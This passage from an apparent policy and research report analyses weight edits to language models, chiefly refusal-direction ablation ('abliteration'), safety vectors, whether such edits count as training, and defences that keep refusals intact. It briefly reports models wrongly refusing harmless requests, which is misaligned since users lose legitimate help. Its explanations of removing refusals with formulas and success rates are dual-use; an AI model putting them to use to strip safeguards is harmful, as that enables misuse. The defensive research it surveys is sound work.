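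Suppose one weight is 0.26 in the aligned model and 0.20 in the unaligned copy, so that $\delta_{\text{safe}} = 0.06$ for that weight. Fine-tuning for Hindi moves it to 0.23. Adding half the safety vector brings it back to 0.26, but if good Hindi depended on the value 0.23, the repair has undone some of that learning. Subtracting the whole vector from the aligned model gives 0.20, the value in the unaligned copy. The same vector can therefore restore refusals when added or remove them when subtracted.

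Later methods try to extract a purer safety vector. *LSSF* (2026) keeps only the vector's low-rank safety components and adds them to a fine-tuned model. *EnchTable* (2025) argues that plain task arithmetic has limited stability and generalisation, so it constrains the training that produces the vector, then scales the vector to reduce interference with the model's other tasks.

Han and Takahashi use a direction, as ablation does, so they don't need an unsafe model. They extract a safety direction from a chat model's activations and turn it into a patch, a rank-one weight change that operators can add to other versions of that model and later remove. They tested it on eight public versions of Llama 3.2 1B, which scored an average of 4.9 points lower on safety than the official chat model. The patch improved safety by about 8.5 points and had little effect on general ability or on refusals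 of harmless requests. On Qwen models, gains in safety involved sharper trade-offs with both. They don't claim that the patch can withstand an attacker who has the weights, and they warn that publishing such directions could also help people remove safeguards.

### Stopping a model from refusing harmless requests

A model that declines to explain how to kill a Python process (a running program) has made a false refusal. The request is harmless, but the word "kill" makes it look dangerous. In October 2024, Wang, Hu and colleagues, in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, proposed correcting false refusals by removing a direction from the model's activations. To find that direction, they averaged the model's activations on harmless requests it wrongly declined and subtracted the average for ordinary harmless requests.

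Simply ablating this false-refusal direction raised Llama 2 7B Chat's compliance with a difficult set of harmless requests from 14.8% to 100%, but it also raised compliance with harmful requests from 2.3% to 46.1%. The false-refusal direction overlapped with the ordinary refusal direction, so removing the first also removed part of the second.

The solution was to take out the overlap first. If $w$ is the false-refusal vector and $r$ is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1, then

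$$w' = w - \lambda\, r(r^\top w).$$

With $\lambda = 1$, this removes the whole component of $w$ along $r$. Take $r = (0.6, 0.8)$, as in the earlier two-number model, and let $w = (2, 1)$. Then $r^\top w = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2$, and

$$w' = (2, 1) - 2 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, -0.6).$$

This vector is at right angles to $r$, because $0.6 \times 0.8 - 0.8 \times 0.6 = 0$. Ablating it from the activation $(3, 1)$ gives $(1.56, 2.08)$, which still has a component of 2.6 along $r$. The signal for ordinary refusals is therefore unchanged.

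With this correction, Llama 2 7B Chat complied with 65.6% of the difficult harmless requests and only 3.1% of the harmful ones. Wang and colleagues also checked the harmful replies with a classifier, which measured a somewhat larger increase in compliance, from 1.6% to 5.4%. The method reduced false refusals on the difficult set in each of five models, and scores on tests of general ability changed by about one percentage point at most. For Llama 2 70B, compliance with the harmless requests rose from 4.7% to 30.5%, while compliance with harmful ones fell slightly. Llama 3 8B also became more helpful, but its compliance with harmful requests roughly doubled, from 3.1% to 6.1%.

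Lowering $\lambda$ leaves some of the overlap in $w'$, so ablation then weakens genuine refusals as well. Wang and colleagues present this as a useful way to adjust a model's caution. With the full correction, one model refused to explain how to cut the heads off fish for cooking. As they lowered $\lambda$, it first answered with odd warnings about the health of the fish, and then gave instructions without the warnings. Few people would object to that change, but compliance with harmful requests also tended to rise as $\lambda$ fell. No value of $\lambda$ clearly separates correcting false refusals from removing a safeguard.

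Wang and colleagues' edit can also be made permanent with the same projection of the weight matrices that weight orthogonalization uses. An inspector who knew only an edit's inputs would therefore struggle to tell whether it made a model safer. The table lists each edit's own inputs, not the data used earlier to train a second model.

| Edit | Original weights | Second model | Example prompts | Possible effects on safeguards |
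|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal-direction ablation | Yes | No | Harmful and harmless requests | Weakens refusal |
| Subtracting a task vector | Yes | Yes, to calculate the vector | None | Reduces an unwanted behaviour such as toxicity, or undoes safety training |
| Removing safety-critical weights | Yes | No | Refused harmful requests and ordinary instructions | Weakens refusal, with damage to general ability if the selection is poor |
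| Removing the least safety-relevant weights | Yes | No | Refused harmful requests | Can slightly strengthen resistance to attacks |
| Adding a safety vector | Yes | Yes, an aligned model and an unaligned copy | None | Restores refusals lost in fine-tuning |
| Attaching a safety-direction patch | Yes | Yes, the official chat model | Harmful and harmless requests | Strengthens refusal, sometimes with more false refusals |
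| Ablating a false-refusal direction | Yes | No | Harmful requests, harmless requests and harmless requests that look harmful | Reduces false refusals, and can weaken genuine ones if the directions overlap |

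## When does a weight edit count as learning?

An exemption for weight changes made without learning needs a way to recognise learning. People who say that abliteration works "without training" might mean that it uses no gradients, involves no repeated optimisation against an objective, needs no data or takes very little compute. Someone who ablates the refusal direction only while the model runs could add that the stored weights never change. All five claims are false of pre-training, so it hardly matters there which one people mean, but some are true of edits that remove refusals and others are false.

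### Five possible tests

Under a gradient test, a process involves learning if it uses the gradient of a loss to adjust the weights or other numbers. The test covers almost all current pre-training and most fine-tuning.

Under an objective test, learning means repeatedly trying something, scoring the result and using the score to do better. The test covers any method of improvement, whether or not it uses gradients. Of the five tests, it is the closest to Afdideh and colleagues' definition of training.

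The word "repeatedly" is essential here, because a single calculation can also minimise something. Rounding a weight to the nearest permitted value minimises its distance from the original. So does weight orthogonalization, since

$$W' = W - r(r^\top W) = \underset{M:\; r^\top M = 0}{\arg\min}\; \lVert M - W \rVert^2.$$

$W'$ is the closest matrix to $W$ that never writes to the refusal direction $r$, measured by the sum of squared differences between their entries, so the edit solves a minimisation problem. Rounding a model's weights to fit it on a phone does too, and would count as training if solving any minimisation problem counted as learning. Requiring repeated steps would exclude some methods that textbooks treat as machine learning. For example, a statistician can fit a straight line to data with a single formula and get the same line that gradient descent reaches step by step.

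Under a data test, a change involves learning if examples determine it. This is closest to the everyday idea of learning, in which someone picks up a pattern from experience and applies it to new cases. A compute test measures the number of operations, to pick out the huge training runs that produce the most powerful models. Under a stored-weights test, only changes saved in the model's weights count, which distinguishes altering a model from running it.

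### From a formula to an optimiser

The simplest edit for removing refusals uses a direct formula. It takes the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts, and projects that direction out of the weight matrices. This requires data, but no gradients or iterative optimisation. Arditi and colleagues calculated their averages from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, and different prompts would have given a somewhat different direction. The edited models also complied with harmful requests that were not among these prompts, so the edit generalised.

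The data test is less clear if someone else has published the direction. An operator who downloads it can apply the formula without using any examples, and will get the same weights as an operator who computed the direction from prompts.

Arditi and colleagues' full method added a selection step to the direct formula. They calculated directions at many points in the network and tested each one on another 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts. They then applied the formula to the direction that best prevented refusal when removed and caused it when added, while changing little else.

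This method has an objective, but it uses the scores only to choose from a fixed list. Few people would describe choosing among three candidates as training, though picking the best of a million random changes to a model would be a crude form of optimisation. A drafter could count a process as learning only if the scores from one round influence what it tries in the next. That rule is clear but somewhat arbitrary for very long lists.

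An automated search over the edit's settings uses feedback. In Young's searches, software varied about ten settings, such as the strength of the edit, and scored each edited model on how often it refused and how far its replies to harmless requests had drifted from the original's. The search began with random settings, then used the earlier scores to choose new ones, for up to 100 attempts in total. Every attempt produces a different set of weights, and the search improves them against an objective, although ten settings are very few compared with billions of weights. The search can also overfit, which means doing well on the prompts that guide it and worse on others. Young therefore tested the finished models on separate prompts, as researchers normally do after training.

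The operator can also optimise the matrices directly, without the formula. The operator defines a loss that is low when a matrix produces similar outputs for harmful and harmless requests while keeping its outputs for harmless requests unchanged. An algorithm then adjusts the matrix step by step to reduce the loss.

Young calls all these edits "fine-tuning-free" because they need no end-to-end gradient training, which traces gradients back from the model's final output through the whole network. That description is accurate, but the algorithm that optimises the matrices still uses gradients. It calculates them from a separate loss for each matrix, and it meets every test for training except the one based on compute.

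*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* describes a mixed case, in which gradient descent finds the direction and a formula applies it. The researchers start with a random direction $r$ and repeat the step

$$r \leftarrow r - \eta\,\nabla_r L, \qquad L = \lambda_{\text{abl}}L_{\text{abl}} + \lambda_{\text{add}}L_{\text{add}} + \lambda_{\text{ret}}L_{\text{ret}},$$

rescaling $r$ to length 1 each time. The loss $L_{\text{abl}}$ falls as the model becomes more likely to answer harmful requests with $r$ removed, and $L_{\text{add}}$ falls as it becomes more likely to refuse harmless ones with $r$ added. The last part, $L_{\text{ret}}$, penalises the direction if removing it changes the model's replies to harmless requests. The $\lambda$ terms set the importance of each part.

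Ablating the usual difference of averages lowered TruthfulQA scores in all seven models tested, and using the optimised direction instead reduced that loss by 40% on average. Gradient descent adjusts only the few thousand numbers in $r$, while the model's weights stay frozen. If the operator then writes the projection into the weights, that step applies a direct formula without gradients, but the process as a whole still includes gradient descent.

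The table shows how three of the tests apply, with simple rounding for comparison.

| Kind of weight change | Gradients | Repeated improvement against an objective | Example data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding to the nearest permitted value | No | No | No |
| Direct formula | No | No | Yes, unless the operator already has the direction |
| Formula applied to the best of several candidates | No | No, only a choice from a fixed list | Yes |
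| Automated search over settings | No | Yes | Yes |
| Numerical optimisation of the matrices | Yes, for each matrix | Yes | Yes |
| Direction found by gradient descent, applied by formula | Yes, for the direction | Yes, for the direction | Yes |

The other two tests don't distinguish between these rows. Every process in the table changes the stored weights if the operator saves the result, and none needs much compute. For Young's larger models (22 to 32 billion parameters), a complete search on one high-end chip took a median of 18 minutes for edits that remove directions and 81 minutes for numerical optimisation. A chip of that class performs at most about $10^{15}$ operations per second, so 81 minutes is at most about $5 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP, or about 1/2,000 of the $10^{22}$ FLOP at which monitoring would begin under Scher and colleagues' draft.

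### Learning without gradients

Search can also teach a model new skills, so exempting every process that uses no gradients would exempt some forms of learning. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used search to fine-tune all the weights of several language models without calculating any gradients.

An evolution strategy makes $N$ copies of a model and adds different random noise to the weights of each one. If the noise for copy $n$ is $\varepsilon_n$, its weights are $\theta + \sigma\varepsilon_n$, where $\sigma$ sets the size of the noise. Each copy attempts the task and receives a score. The software converts the scores to a common scale, on which $Z_n$ is positive for better-than-average copies and negative for worse ones, and updates the original model:

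$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} Z_n\,\varepsilon_n.$$

Suppose one weight is 0.50, and two copies have noise of $+1$ and $-1$. With $\sigma = 0.1$, their values are 0.60 and 0.40. If the copy with 0.60 does better, the scaled scores are $+1$ and $-1$, and with $\alpha = 0.02$ the update is

$$0.02 \times \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1)(1) + (-1)(-1)\right] = 0.02.$$

The weight moves to 0.52, towards the better copy, and the next round starts from there. Across all the weights, the sum roughly estimates the direction in which the score rises fastest, which is what a gradient would provide.

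Qiu and colleagues used only 30 copies per round. They tested the method on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Accuracy for a Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion parameters rose from 10.0% to 60.5%, while the best result from reinforcement learning was 32.5%. The evolution strategy also did better than reinforcement learning on the other six models they compared. These results show that a process without gradients can adjust billions of weights to improve performance on an objective. Countdown is a narrow task and the largest model had only 8 billion parameters, so the results are too limited to show that evolution can replace gradient descent in general.

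Other researchers have used gradient-free methods for similar purposes. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes an objective that depends on how a model's answer to a question relates to its separate answer about whether it knows. Standard backpropagation, which calculates gradients, cannot handle the two separate inputs together, so the paper uses an evolution strategy to adjust the weights. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) cites several earlier gradient-free methods that performed about as well as full fine-tuning, but finds that pre-training requires many more copies of the model per update.

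A treaty that exempted all gradient-free changes would exempt some effective ways to train a model, such as evolution strategies. The automated searches that remove refusals work on the same principle but adjust a few settings instead of every weight.

### Does only new capability count?

Someone who wants the exemption to cover abliteration could reply that only a process able to add new capability should count as learning. This definition is appealing in a treaty meant to stop AI systems from becoming more powerful. Neither removing a direction nor rounding a model's weights teaches it anything new, so both would remain exempt. Evolution strategies would count as learning because they can teach a model to solve puzzles it could not solve before.

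Task vectors make it harder to distinguish weight edits from learning. In *Reasoning Vectors*, Zbeeb, Hammoud and Ghanem (2025) used two public versions of a Qwen 2.5 model that other developers had fine-tuned on the same school mathematics problems. One version had learned from worked answers and the other through reinforcement learning. The researchers subtracted the first version's weights from the second's and added the difference to the official chat model, without further training.

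Adding the vector to the 1.5-billion-parameter model raised its accuracy on school mathematics from 45.1% to 47.7%, and on BigBenchHard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, from 6.7% to 16.9%. Subtracting the vector lowered the mathematics score to 33.4%. Adding the vector to the 7-billion-parameter model raised its mathematics score by 3.6 percentage points but lowered its score on science questions by 1.5 points.

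Zbeeb and colleagues report larger gains when they also told the edited model to think step by step. They don't report results for the unedited chat model with the same instruction, so those figures combine the effects of the vector and the prompt. Each result also comes from a single run. The jump on BigBenchHard may partly reflect better-formatted answers, since the original score was so low. *Leveraging Parameter Space Symmetries for Reasoning Skill Transfer in LLMs* (2025) notes that conflicting weight changes can reduce performance in such transfers, especially when the models have diverged. Still, the results are reasonable evidence that simple addition can transfer part of a skill.

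The capability a model gains when two lists of numbers are added together is new to that model. If that is enough, the addition counts as learning, even though it uses no gradients, objective or data. If the capability has to be new to the world, the addition isn't learning, but neither is ordinary fine-tuning that teaches a small model something a larger one can already do.

The capability test also gives the wrong answer for refusal. Developers use gradient descent to teach a model to decline harmful requests, and others use it to make the model comply again. Both are clearly training, though neither has to add any capability. Assessors would also struggle to apply the test to a model that refuses, because the model scores zero on the questions it declines. After an edit, it may score well on those questions without having learned any of the answers from the edit.

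Another way to deal with the reasoning vector is to look at its origin. Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues (2025), in *On Task Vectors and Gradients*, prove that after one pass of gradient descent over a whole dataset, in a single step of size $\eta$, the task vector is exactly

$$\tau = -\eta\,\nabla L(\theta_{\text{base}}).$$

Adding the task vector $-\eta\nabla L(\theta_{\text{base}})$ to the base model gives $\theta_{\text{base}} - \eta\nabla L(\theta_{\text{base}})$, which is one step of gradient descent. Adding the vectors for several tasks is equivalent to one step of training on all of them together. After more passes, adding the vectors and training on the tasks together give results that differ by a term of order $\eta^2$, which is small when the steps are small. *Model Merging* (2026) therefore describes task arithmetic as approximate gradient descent on several tasks.

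Zhou and colleagues ran their experiments on image tasks, and the proof doesn't apply exactly to the more advanced optimisers that developers normally use for language models. It also doesn't directly cover Zbeeb and colleagues' vector, which is the difference between two fine-tuned models. But the proof shows that "no gradients" can be a misleading description of task arithmetic, because the person who adds the vector relies on gradients that somebody else has already calculated.

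### Which tests could a law rely on?

The objective test is the best legal definition of learning among the five. It covers gradient descent, evolution strategies, automated searches and numerical optimisation, but leaves out simple rounding. It should apply to repeated improvement of the weights or of anything used to calculate them. Otherwise it would exclude a search over settings, or a direction found by gradient descent.

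The drafter still has to decide whether training done before the edit counts. If it does, adding a task vector is learning, but so is averaging several trained models, a form of merging that the exemption was supposed to allow. If only the operator's own work counts, adding a skill that someone else trained is not learning. Some routine engineering would also be classed as learning, because developers sometimes search for the best way to round or merge a model. These problems seem manageable if the treaty places such edits in a low-compute category with light duties.

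The other tests are less suitable as definitions of learning. Gradients are good evidence that learning took place, but their absence is only weak evidence that it didn't. A data test would count some compression methods as learning, because they run sample text through a model to decide how to round or prune it, but it would not count copying a task vector. Compute can help decide which training runs deserve attention, and a change to the stored weights can determine when the rules on weight changes apply, but neither separates learning from other calculations.

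If an edit counts as learning only when it uses feedback, the non-learning exemption covers a direct formula and a formula applied to the best of several candidates. It does not cover automated search, numerical optimisation or a direction found by gradient descent. Two operators could therefore save the same edited weights, one after a single calculation and the other after a search, and only the second would count as having trained a model.

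## How reliably do the edits work, and can developers prevent them?

Some newer models keep more of their refusals after these edits than their predecessors did, but others don't. Researchers have suggested that the resistant models may not rely on a single refusal direction, though they disagree about whether any model does. A treaty would have less reason to mention these edits if newer models generally resisted them.

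### One direction or several?

Arditi and colleagues stopped most refusals in 13 models by removing one direction from each. In February 2025, Tom Wollschläger, Jannes Elstner and colleagues argued in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* that one direction is only part of the mechanism. They used gradient descent to search for a whole cone of directions,

$$\{\lambda_1 b_1 + \lambda_2 b_2 + \dots + \lambda_n b_n\}, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0,$$

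in which $b_1, \dots, b_n$ are at right angles to each other and every direction controls refusal. With two dimensions, the cone is the quarter of a plane between two perpendicular arrows. The $\lambda$ terms can't be negative, because reversing an arrow could weaken refusal where the others strengthen it.

To test each cone, the team drew 256 random directions from it and ablated them one at a time. Cones of up to five dimensions worked in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested, but more of the sampled directions failed as the number of dimensions rose. Larger Qwen models supported cones with more dimensions, perhaps because their residual streams are larger, with 5,120 numbers per token in the 14-billion-parameter model and 1,536 in the 1.5-billion one.

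A cone doesn't prove that a model has several separate mechanisms, because perpendicular directions can still affect each other in later layers. Suppose an activation extends 2 units along $r$ and 2 units along a perpendicular direction $v$, and a later layer adds half of the $r$ component to $v$. The component along $v$ rises to 3, but it stays at 2 if $r$ is ablated first. Wollschläger and colleagues observed such interactions, so they searched for refusal directions that leave each other's strength unchanged at every layer they measured. They found several, each of which prevented refusals more often than a random direction did. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several together also worked better than removing one.

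In these experiments, the search used the same target answers for every direction, and the team produced those answers by ablating the ordinary refusal direction. They acknowledge that this may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

In the main experiment on the other side, from *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, steering a model along the directions for different kinds of refusal produced nearly the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and wrongly refusing harmless ones. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, take this to mean that the directions affect how a model refuses more than whether it refuses. Young cites two further supporting results. Han Wang and colleagues (2026) found that one dimension was enough to steer refusals made on safety grounds. Pan and colleagues (2025) found one dominant direction in Llama 3 8B and smaller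 ones, such as one for role-play, that adjust its effect.

Refusal might also be spread more widely through the network, but there is less evidence for this. Young mentions a 2026 experiment by Labunets on a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. In that experiment, more varied refusal openings were associated with refusal-related changes across more dimensions and with weaker effects from removing one direction. But when Lan and colleagues (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter model adversarial safety training, its refusal signal moved to a different part of the network and remained low-dimensional.

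The findings of the two main experiments can both be right. Wollschläger and colleagues counted the directions that can stop a refusal, while the steering experiment tested whether different directions have different effects. A model could have several directions that all influence the same decision. We also can't tell from the geometry how easily someone can edit a model, because removing one of several directions may be enough to stop refusals.

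### Are newer models harder to edit?

The developer of an optimisation-based editing method claimed that direction-based edits work well on older models but increasingly fail on new ones. In November 2026, Young published what appears to be the first independent test of this claim. He compared five pairs of models, each made up of an older and a newer release 9 to 23 months apart. The models in four pairs had 22 to 32 billion parameters each, and those in the fifth were smaller.

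Young edited every model with several direction-based methods and with the optimisation-based one, which adjusts the weight matrices directly. Each search had the same nominal number of attempts, and from each Young kept the version with the fewest refusals, provided its predictions on harmless prompts had stayed close to the original model's. A language model called WildGuard then labelled the replies to 972 held-out harmful prompts.

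The unedited models refused 80.2% of these prompts, and the edited ones refused 31.5%. Some edited models refused less than 1% of the prompts, but one still refused about 90%, as many as before the edit.

The table shows how much more the newer model in each pair refused than the older one, in percentage points. A negative number means the newer model refused less.

| Older and newer release | Before editing | After direction-based edits (average) | After optimisation-based edit |
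|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B and Qwen 3.8 27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B and Gemma 4 31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo 2 32B and OLMo 3.1 32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Mistral Small 2409 and 3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3.5 4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

The first column matters because a newer model may refuse more after an edit only because it already refused more before the edit. The newer Mistral Small refused 17.9 points more than its predecessor before editing and slightly less afterwards, so the edits removed the whole improvement. In both Qwen pairs, the gap between the models was about the same after direction-based edits as before.

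The OLMo pair provides the best evidence that a newer model resists editing. Before editing, the two models refused about equally often, but after direction-based edits the newer one refused 36.9 points more. The optimisation-based edit worked about equally well on both, so the newer model resisted only the direction-based edits. The Gemma increase is much weaker evidence because it came entirely from 200 prompts about malicious code that Young had compiled himself, on which the newer model refused 49.3 points more. On the other 772 prompts, from public test sets, it refused 6.8 points less.

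These figures also depend on how hard Young searched. Other people had already published edited versions of some of the same models, and he tested eight of them. Four refused less often than his own best version; one refused 0.7% of the prompts, compared with 10.8% for his. A capable operator would therefore leave no more refusals than Young did, and possibly far fewer.

Chance affects the results too, because an automated search can end with a different edit each time. Young repeated the searches only for the small pair. Refusal changed in all ten repeats, by a median of 9.4 points and by as much as 25.2. With the optimisation-based edit, the 14.2-point gap between the two small models disappeared. From these repeats, Young estimated that the result of a single search has a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 9.15 points. The difference between two independent searches then has a standard deviation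 of

$$\sigma\sqrt{2} = 9.15 \times 1.414 \approx 12.9 \text{ points}.$$

A gap between two models has to exceed about twice that, or 25.9 points, to be clearly distinguishable from chance. Only 5 of the 16 gaps that Young measured for individual methods in the larger pairs were that big. He also recalculated the uncertainty assuming that results vary less when a model refuses almost everything or almost nothing. The OLMo increase was the only average in the table's last two columns that was clearly distinguishable from chance under both the original and the recalculated uncertainty. Even that finding relies on small models to estimate how much results vary for large ones.

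Young's results therefore don't support the general claim that newer models are harder to edit. The paired models also differ in size, architecture and training, so the OLMo result doesn't show that better safety training caused the resistance. Young cites a separate test of 24 open models, in which size did not predict how easily a model lost its refusals.

### Counting refusals

Many editing tools count refusals by searching replies for phrases such as "I cannot". This takes little compute, but it misses evasive replies and can count compliance as refusal. For example, a reply that gives full instructions for a scam and ends with "I cannot recommend this" counts as a refusal.

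When Young searched the full replies of edited models, keyword matching counted 8.4 points more refusals than the judge did, mainly because of warnings that appeared late in long answers. When he searched only the first 100 tokens, the two methods' averages across models were within half a point of each other. But on individual models they still differed by 7.0 points on average, with the keyword count sometimes higher and sometimes lower. An average across models can therefore make keyword counts look much more reliable than they are.

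Cohen's kappa measures how often two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of replies on which they agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance agreement gives 0. Between full-reply keyword counts and the judge, kappa was 0.73 for the unedited models and only 0.40 for the larger edited ones. Keywords therefore seem least reliable for the models that people most want to measure with them.

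The judge, WildGuard, may also be wrong. In an earlier comparison that Young cites, agreement with human labels (kappa) was 0.61 for WildGuard and 0.37 for keyword matching, but nobody has checked WildGuard against people on edited models. A second automatic judge mostly agreed with WildGuard ($\kappa = 0.82$), although both could make the same errors. OLMo's developer also made WildGuard, and OLMo's training data included prompts from WildGuard's data set. The overlap probably matters little for the OLMo result, since the increase was still 32.3 points with the second judge.

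An edited model that doesn't refuse does not always give a harmful answer. Of the larger edited models' replies that were not refusals, another classifier labelled about 75% as harmful. Young collected only one reply per prompt. Young also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, so the results may not apply to models that reason before they answer.

### Training a model to refuse without the direction

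One way to protect refusal is to train the model to refuse while its refusal direction is missing. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, fine-tuned models on about 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals and about 5,000 harmless conversations. During training, they ablated the refusal direction for a random share $p$ of the harmful requests. In simplified form, the loss is

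$$L = p\,L_{\text{ablated}} + (1-p)\,L_{\text{normal}} + L_{\text{helpful}}.$$

The first two terms fall when the model refuses harmful requests, one with ablation and one without, and the third falls when it answers harmless requests. To reduce $L_{\text{ablated}}$, the model has to base its refusals on signals other than the ablated direction. Training also changes the direction, so Yu and colleagues recalculated it every few steps.

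They tested three models and compared the method with ordinary refusal training on the same data. The table shows the share of harmful requests the models answered under ablation, and their scores on MMLU, the multi-subject exam.

| Model | No defence | Ordinary refusal training | Training with ablation | MMLU before and after training with ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.3% | 50.8% | 10.4% | 65.9 and 65.2 |
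| Mistral 7B | 85.6% | 70.0% | 21.1% | 58.9 and 58.2 |
| Gemma 7B | 92.8% | 44.2% | 18.8% | 52.0 and 52.4 |

Training models to refuse without the direction made a large difference compared with ordinary refusal training. MMLU scores hardly changed, and scores for conversation quality fell slightly. Mistral 7B answered 88.4% of harmless requests that look dangerous, down from 92.4%, but ordinary refusal training had the same effect. The defence did not stop every attack that relied on the wording of a prompt.

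Brugere and colleagues later tested this defence as part of a larger comparison. They trained seven defences, including their own, on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and attacked each defended model in five ways. Measuring harm alone would have been misleading, because a broken model can't give useful harmful answers. One defended model had a harm score of 0.003 but refused 86% of harmless requests. Their score therefore also covers the quality of the replies:

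$$\text{Score} = (1-H)\times\min(C,\,D,\,1-O)\times\min\!\left(1,\frac{M}{M_0}\right).$$

$H$ is the average harm across the attacks, $C$ is the share of replies that are coherent, $D$ is the share that answer the question directly, and $O$ is the share of harmless requests the model refuses. $M$ and $M_0$ are the MMLU scores with and without the defence.

The defence from Yu and colleagues averaged 0.391 on this measure, compared with 0.469 for models with no defence. It scored below the undefended model in five of the eight cases, but it improved the score on a Mistral 7B model from 0.251 to 0.373. Yu and colleagues had not tried the defence on most of the other models. Brugere and colleagues, who were promoting a rival defence, used the published default settings without adjusting them for each model. The defence may still work well on the models it was designed for, but it doesn't seem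 to transfer reliably to others.

ART, a related 2026 method from Kuo and colleagues, did better in the same comparison, averaging 0.556 and beating the undefended model in six of eight cases. Young also cites DeepRefusal (2025), which ablates the direction at random during training and reportedly cut attack success by about 95%. Defences against harmful fine-tuning offer much less protection against ablation. Young reports that Kuo and colleagues found ablation succeeded 79% to 98% of the time against Llama 3.1 8B with such defences, and 99% of the time without them.

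### Spreading refusal over a longer answer

*An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) argues that abliteration can easily isolate and remove ordinary refusals because they are short and sound alike. The researchers fine-tuned models on longer refusals, which give a neutral overview of the topic, decline the request, and briefly explain the ethical reason. For example, a model trained this way might explain what passports are for before declining to say how to forge one. Training on these longer refusals spreads the refusal signal across many tokens.

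After ablation, the defended version of Llama 2 7B still refused 92.7% of harmful requests, while those of Qwen 2.5 3B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B refused 90.9% and 96.7%. Young reports that refusal in comparable undefended models dropped by 70% to 80%.

The defended models scored 100% for coherence before ablation, though their refusals were longer. Ablation lowered the MMLU scores of two defended models, from 46.4 to 41.8 for Llama 2 7B and from 59.6 to 54.4 for the smallest Qwen. An operator who ablates a defended model may therefore end up with a less capable one.

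Brugere and colleagues did not include this defence in their comparison, and they note that its developers tested it only against the usual way of calculating the direction. The three models are also small and fairly old. Longer refusals are harder to detect, since a keyword search that covers only the opening of a reply could miss a refusal that comes after the overview.

### Hiding the direction

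An attacker has to find the refusal direction before removing it, so some developers have tried to disguise it. Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, published in August, replaces the direction with a random vector $a$, called an alias. In its simplest form, the edit to a matrix that writes to the residual stream is

$$W' = W + (a-r)(r^\top W) = \underbrace{W - r(r^\top W)}_{\text{ablation}} + \underbrace{a(r^\top W)}_{\text{alias}}.$$

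The first part is the same edit that removes refusal. The second puts the lost signal back along $a$. In the earlier two-number model, $r = (0.6, 0.8)$ and the output $(3, 1)$ has a component of 2.6 along $r$. Ablation changes the output to $(1.44, -1.08)$. If the alias is $(0.1, 0)$, the edit adds $2.6 \times (0.1, 0) = (0.26, 0)$, which gives $(1.70, -1.08)$. Later layers would not respond to this as a signal to refuse, so Truong also edits the matrices that read from the stream to make their outputs as close as possible to what they would have been for $(3, 1)$.

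Truong scored models on how much refusal they retained, with higher scores meaning more refusal. After ablation, Llama 3 8B scored 5.69 without the defence and 7.85 with it, compared with 10.03 for the original model without ablation. Gemma 2 9B scored −16.01 without the defence and −1.31 with it, still far below the original's 7.12. Truong acknowledges that ablation still partly works on Gemma.

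The loss of capability also differed between the models. Llama's score fell by less than half a point on MMLU and by 1.4 points on arithmetic word problems. Gemma's fell by 4.9 points on MMLU and from 56.2% to 33.6% on the word problems, which would be a serious loss for most users.

Independent tests did not show that the defence works in general. In Brugere and colleagues' comparison, refusal aliases averaged 0.378 across seven models and scored lower than no defence on four. Gemma 2 2B produced very little harmful output with refusal aliases, but only because it had almost stopped answering questions directly.

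This defence needs no gradient training, but Truong used an automated search to choose its settings, so the process as a whole would count as learning under the objective test. Truong also stresses that developers have to apply it before they first release a model. No defence of this kind makes copies of earlier releases harder to edit.

*Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) also edits the weights of a finished model, but it adds a decoy signal. According to Brugere and colleagues, some neurons produce this signal strongly enough to distort the attacker's averages, so the attacker removes the decoy and leaves refusal in place. Young reports that the defence cut the success of an automated attack on Llama 3 8B from 88.7% to 18%. It came out in September 2026, too late for Brugere and colleagues to test. Another 2026 method that Young cites lets the attacker remove refusal but makes the model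 answer most hazardous requests with false information.

### Making harmful and harmless requests harder to separate

The difference between average activations reveals the refusal direction only if harmful and harmless requests produce clearly different activations. INSEP, the defence that Brugere and colleagues propose, trains a model to make the two groups overlap along that direction. It measures how well they separate with

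$$d = \frac{(m_{\text{harmful}} - m_{\text{harmless}})^2}{v_{\text{harmful}} + v_{\text{harmless}}},$$

where $m$ is the average component along the refusal direction for each group and $v$ is its variance, a measure of how widely the components are spread.

In the two-number model, harmful requests average $(4, 5)$ and harmless ones $(1, 1)$, so their average components along $r$ are 6.4 and 1.4. If both variances are 1, then

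$$d = \frac{(6.4-1.4)^2}{1+1} = 12.5.$$

Shrinking all of a model's activations by the same factor doesn't lower $d$. Halving them would reduce the gap between the two averages to 2.5 and each variance to 0.25, and $2.5^2/0.5$ is still 12.5. If the two averages were only 1 unit apart and the variances kept their original values, $d$ would fall to 0.5.

At each training step, INSEP picks the harmful and harmless prompts that are easiest to separate and adjusts a small set of added weights to reduce $d$. Other parts of the loss train the model to keep refusing what it refused before, keep answering harmless requests, and refuse even when its reply already begins with a few compliant words. The model must still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, so its refusals have to depend on signals that ablation doesn't remove.

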